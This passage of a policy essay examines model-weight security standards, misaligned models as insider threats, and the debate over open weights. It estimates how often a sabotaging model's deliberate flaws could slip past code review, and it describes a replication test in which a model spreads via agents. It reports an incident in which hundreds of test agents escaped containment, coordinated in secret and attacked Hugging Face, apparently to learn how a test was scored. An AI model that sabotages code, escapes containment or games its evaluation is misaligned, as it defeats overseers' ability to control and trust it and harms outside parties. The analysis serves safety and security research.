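That puts a lot of weight on the people who review the code. Suppose two people check each change independently, and each notices 90 per cent of deliberate flaws. Both miss a given flaw 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). What this means over many changes depends on what the company does when it finds a flaw:

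- If the company recognises the first flaw it finds as sabotage and stops using the model, the model has about a 1 per cent chance of getting a flaw through beforehand.
- If each flaw looks like an ordinary mistake, the company corrects it and carries on. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one flaw has got through is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100).

A human saboteur would have the same advantage, but few engineers could make 100 attempts without someone questioning their competence. Companies are used to models making mistakes, so they may be slower to become suspicious.

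The calculation also assumes that the reviewers are independent. Two-person approval works because two people rarely share the same hidden motive. If a company saved time by having one copy of a model check another copy's work, both might miss or ignore the same flaw, and the second approval would add very little protection. RAND's rule specifies two people, so a company that followed it literally would avoid this problem. Companies will be more tempted to relax the rule if models write more code than people have time to read.

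### Harm without a stolen file

The third objection is that a model can do a great deal of harm without taking its weights anywhere. It could commit sabotage, for example, or give bad advice to a customer who trusts it. A model can even spread without copying its weights. In another of the tasks Anthropic proposed in 2023, the model under test had to write a simple program that would spread to poorly protected computers on a test network. Each computer would then run an agent, a program that uses a language model to decide what to do next. The agents would send their requests to Anthropic's API, so the weights would stay on Anthropic's servers.

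A security team that watched only for large outgoing files would see nothing unusual in this. The developer could still stop such agents by closing the accounts they used, which it could not do if they ran on a stolen copy. But it would first have to notice them among its ordinary customers and find all their accounts. To pass Anthropic's test, which accounted for such countermeasures, the program had to keep working on a new machine after the testers had shut down the earlier machines and disabled their access keys.

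Preventing a misaligned model from copying itself out is worth doing even if the model can cause other kinds of harm, so the three objections do not make weight security useless. But a developer also needs separate evidence about what its model can do with the access it already has, and a higher security level does not supply that evidence.

### Misaligned models in the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force has moved closer to treating the model as a possible attacker. In the March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues say the standard addresses models that "may attempt to sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves", and call them "a distinct form of insider threat". They believe the defences against such models "substantially overlap" with those against states. The first version contains no measures specific to misaligned models, but they expect later versions to address these models more directly.

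The claim of overlap is much more convincing for exfiltration than for sabotage. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a model as much as it would slow a spy, but it would not prevent a model from falsifying an experiment. On sabotage, the draft goes further than RAND's report, because it aims to protect integrity as well as secrecy. Its rules on signed code and checks on incoming data would make some kinds of tampering harder, but neither addresses a model that does its assigned work badly on purpose.

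The gap has a practical reason. The draft deals with buildings and chips first, and a developer can probably change the software around a model much faster than it can rebuild a data centre. But some measures against misaligned models may also need special hardware or a different building, so a developer that planned only for theft might have to rebuild later. Thiergart and colleagues already accept that the threat affects construction. Which of the government's rules for secure rooms apply to a site depends on whether the developer is mainly worried about theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, "autonomy threats" and stolen algorithms.

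Calling the model an insider is useful because it discourages security teams from trusting software just because it runs on the company's own machines. But it may also lead them to rely on their existing insider-threat programmes, which they designed for employees. Anthropic's 2023 sketch of ASL-4 was less detailed than the SL5 draft on almost everything else, but it had two elements aimed at the model itself: an automatic shutdown if a model tried to take its weights or interfere with training, and positive evidence that the model would not undermine the company's safety measures. Later versions of the SL5 standard could build on both.

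### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking abilities when a large group of them broke out of the test and into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked, and less to steal the answers.

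The agents reached out of their test environment and into another company's systems, which they could do without OpenAI's weights being stolen or moved. If METR is right about their purpose, they were seeking information about a test in a way OpenAI had not intended, which is misalignment in the ordinary sense of the word. They did not need to escape from OpenAI to cause trouble that way.

A limit on outgoing data designed to stop weight theft would probably not have prevented such an attack. At RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour, sending out a model's weights would take decades, but an attacker could still send a great many commands, because 400 kilobytes holds about 400,000 characters of plain text, roughly a 200-page book. Cutting off the outside connection completely would have been much more effective, and OpenAI later began training frontier models without live internet access.

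An agent's weights may be stored on one group of servers while its commands run on another. If a developer protected the first group to SL5 and connected the second to the internet, the weights would be very hard to steal, but its agents could still attack someone else. To prevent such attacks, the developer would have to isolate the machines where its agents act as carefully as the ones where it stores the weights.

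For Hugging Face, however, this was an outside attack, which is what RAND's categories describe. It is hard to say which category it belonged to. Seven hundred agents working for three days make 2,100 agent-days. RAND compares OC3 with ten experienced professionals working for several months, which is about 900 person-days if they work for three months. By that count the attack was larger than an OC3 operation, but an agent may do much more or much less in a day than a professional, and many of the agents may have repeated one another's work. A company choosing its security level with criminal gangs and foreign states in mind may also need to consider what another developer's agents could do by accident.

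## Arguments over presenting AI safety as a security problem

RAND's levels describe one part of AI safety in terms that defence and intelligence officials already used. Supporters think this got officials to act, while critics think it led them to focus on the wrong problem. Many critics write about AI and national security in general, so only some of their arguments apply to guarding model weights.

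### The case for security language

The case has four steps:

1. Officials act when they can name an adversary.
2. Weight theft has one, usually a rival state.
3. Guarding weights also makes AI safer, because safeguards and any decision to slow down are worth little once someone else has a copy.
4. Security language therefore wins action that safety language could not.

Nevo appeals to officials in this way when he asks for a national programme to reach SL5. If Americans expect AI to be critical for national security, he writes, they "should start acting like it". In *Locked Down*, an essay written after the Hugging Face attack, Leicht suggests that officials will respond, because modern states have taken control of one powerful technology after another, from tanks to supercomputers. He expects politicians to give up their attachment to open markets once the danger from AI is visible enough.

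But a danger can be visible without an adversary. Leicht's own example is the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and no enemy was behind them. Governments also regulated nuclear power because of accidents. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had helped to build the atomic bomb, proposed during the Cold War that the risk from nuclear power should stay below about 100 deaths a year per million people. He based this limit on the risks people accept in ordinary life. So officials can act on a safety problem if experts give them something to measure. Developers have no such figure for misalignment, which may explain why theft was easier to present better than the lack of an adversary does.

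There is also less evidence of the adversary than the argument suggests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. Presumably this does not count the leaks of Llama and Mistral models that RAND mentioned. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the proposal for AI Assurance Levels, replies that hackers might break into a company without the public ever finding out. He also recalls in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government. States do steal sensitive files on a large scale, but the claim that one will steal a frontier model's weights is still a prediction.

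The link between theft and safety is the strongest part of the argument. A thief can strip a model's safeguards, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft by a rival state could also erase years of advantage and make a race worse. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend three months on safety tests. It will finish the tests three months ahead if its weights are secure, but three months behind if the rival steals them on the first day and can keep up the same pace. A developer that expects theft has little reason to stop for the tests.

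Some critics argue that security strong enough to stop a state would in effect shut a developer down, and a less careful one would take its place. Brundage takes this concern seriously. In 2025, he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that slowed research by 50 per cent would be untenable. He would therefore protect only the weights, and only those of models that need it, and have governments and companies share the cost of developing the technology.

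Brundage points out that the private keys behind secure internet traffic would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because the most important keys can stay in a vault most of the time, while a popular model's weights have to run on many machines all day.

The hardest claim to prove is that security arguments led to action that safety arguments could not have. Congress wrote protection against AI theft into its defence act for 2026, but we can't tell whether a safety argument would have failed there. Some states have taken up safety directly. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 2026) reported that the two companies had endorsed different versions of a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts. Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests for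 catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the results.

### The case against it

Critics make four claims:

1. Security language presents the developer as the party to protect, never as a source of risk.
2. It favours reasons for racing a rival state.
3. It brings secrecy and clearances, which reduce outside scrutiny and concentrate power.
4. It draws effort to theft because theft can be graded.

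Nevo's essay shows why critics make the first claim. He wants to protect America's "strategic AI assets" from theft, malicious changes and sabotage, all of which are harms that others do to the developer. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about how much risk society should accept. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy a technical expert's role is only to measure risk, and elected representatives and regulators decide how much is acceptable.

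Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military uses of AI, but their argument also fits the history of the security levels. RAND left others to decide which models need which level, and in practice the companies decided for themselves.

However, officials could also use the language of security to treat developers as the source of the danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, compares AI with nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens and objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous. Government agencies would instead define hazard levels for AI, including levels for loss of control, and set the safeguards each one requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as Pentagon staff already work inside weapons factories.

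The claim about racing has better evidence, at least as a description of what politicians say. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes Vice President Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris, in which Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry and said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces. The same year, the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was needed to avoid losing to China. The ban did not become law.

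Abiri, a law professor, argues that giving up safety rules to win the AI race makes sense only if three things are true: a lead lasts, rules slow innovation a great deal, and speed brings more security than oversight does. He rejects all three. Against the idea that a lead lasts, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. This is also a reason not to rely too much on weight security, because if a rival can nearly catch up in about a year without stealing anything, good security protects a lead only for a short time.

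Supporters reply that protecting weights can slow a race. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware that keeps custody of the weights could help countries verify one another's promises about who may use a model. Brundage wants stealing a model to cost much more than building it again. A state that could no longer steal a model would have to train its own, which takes longer, but it might also spend more on its own programme. Both effects are predictions, and even a secure lead makes AI safer only if the developer uses some of it to proceed more cautiously.

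The worry about secrecy is partly about what American officials are already doing. Leicht writes that they have restricted some frontier models to trusted partners, moved control of AI policy towards the intelligence agencies, and refused to publish a long-awaited framework on access to frontier models. He says they have begun by asking about open models, and he expects them to move on to harder questions about distillation, jailbreaks and whether someone could steal the weights from a company's data centre.

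Developers will answer that a theft is unlikely or would take a long time, but Leicht doubts that this will satisfy an intelligence official. RAND's levels offer the same kind of assurance, since even at SL5 a developer can only plausibly claim to stop most operations. A developer that reports its level honestly may therefore give officials a reason to take more control. Leicht thinks such control could last, because AI depends on chips and data centres that a government can monitor, possibly with AI's help. This prediction is the most serious in the case against security language and the hardest to test in advance.

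Leicht thinks the risks are real and government control is coming, so he wants to divide that control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that companies probably need the government's help but that this help carries its own risks.

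Brundage proposes keeping fewer secrets. He would not try to protect most algorithmic ideas, because dividing a company's research into compartments means fewer people look at each problem. He also thinks that requiring government clearances for everyone would not work. Outsiders can test a model's behaviour through an API without having the weights, so a company can keep the weights secret and still allow a good deal of scrutiny. Researchers who study models' internal workings would lose more than those who test behaviour.

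The last claim, that effort goes to preventing theft, is based mostly on what the standards cover. A security team can now work through RAND's 262 controls for SL3 and report its progress each month. It has no similar list for a misaligned model, so a manager may find the work against theft easier to fund. That is a reasonable guess, but proving it would require figures on how companies divide their spending.

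There are also signs that developers can shift effort to problems other than theft. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI spent heavily on monitoring and containing its own agents, although it had no scale to follow. RAND extended its security levels to algorithmic insights in 2026, but the extension still concerns theft. The November proposal's hazard levels for loss of control would be a bigger change, if someone can work out how to measure them.

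### Whether to close the weights at all

All of this assumes that developers should keep dangerous weights secret. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, disputes that assumption. More than 200 companies and organisations had signed by August, including Google and Meta but not Anthropic. OpenAI also signed, though two days before the letter Axios had described it and Anthropic as jointly warning Washington about powerful open models.

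The signatories argue that open weights are fairer because they let universities, public bodies and small firms build on advanced models, and stop the benefits of AI from going to a few companies. On safety, they write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that if society depends on a few of them, each one is a single point of failure. They add that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

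RAND's finding in 2024 that no developer could reach SL5 gives some support to the argument about breaches, since a model can be stolen even if its owner means to keep it closed. But a state that steals a model may keep it to itself, while a released model is available to everyone. The signatories accept that nobody can take back released weights.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he thinks openness may help attackers at least as much as defenders. A capable model might let someone quickly make a virus that could cause a pandemic, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

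Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. He notes that such a government might train its most dangerous model in secret, so rules about open release would not affect that model.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in how open models are regulated. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, thinks scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, calls Anthropic's position defensible but notes that a rich developer can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team.

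Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" because scientists can modify and study open models more freely.

The evidence is strongest on how easily people can remove an open model's safeguards. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says her team found this "pretty trivial and low-cost", and that the open models it tested were quite comparable to frontier models. She adds that getting information from a model is one small step towards a biological attack, because an attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. Her team therefore recommends barriers throughout this process, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. If those barriers worked well, keeping weights secret would matter less.

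The attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of open models a real example. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open models instead. Defenders therefore sometimes need a model that will not refuse them. A closed developer could also meet that need by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, but it would have to do so before an attack.

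The comparison with open-source software is weaker than the letter suggests, because having the weights does not make a hidden flaw easy to find. The security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Its researchers thought that almost nothing companies run today would detect it. Microsoft and Nvidia, which signed the letter, now advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature before testing its behavior.

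RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes in *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. This does not show that open models are safer, because their developers cannot see and report misuse. RUSI expects open models to become more important to serious crime.

There is also some evidence that open models have made closed ones less valuable to steal. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes a test in which the open Chinese model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's closed model Mythos. Anthropic ran the test itself, and other open models did much worse on a similar one. But if the result holds up, a criminal who wants to attack browsers would gain little by stealing Mythos.

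*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with each decision based on demonstrated safety. This would let developers share most models and guard a few, which is also what Brundage wants. But developers can't correct a mistake about an open model as they can with a closed one, so the tests have to allow for what people may do to the weights after release. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. If China didn't take part, anyone could still download an untested Chinese model, and American rules on release would mostly restrict American developers.
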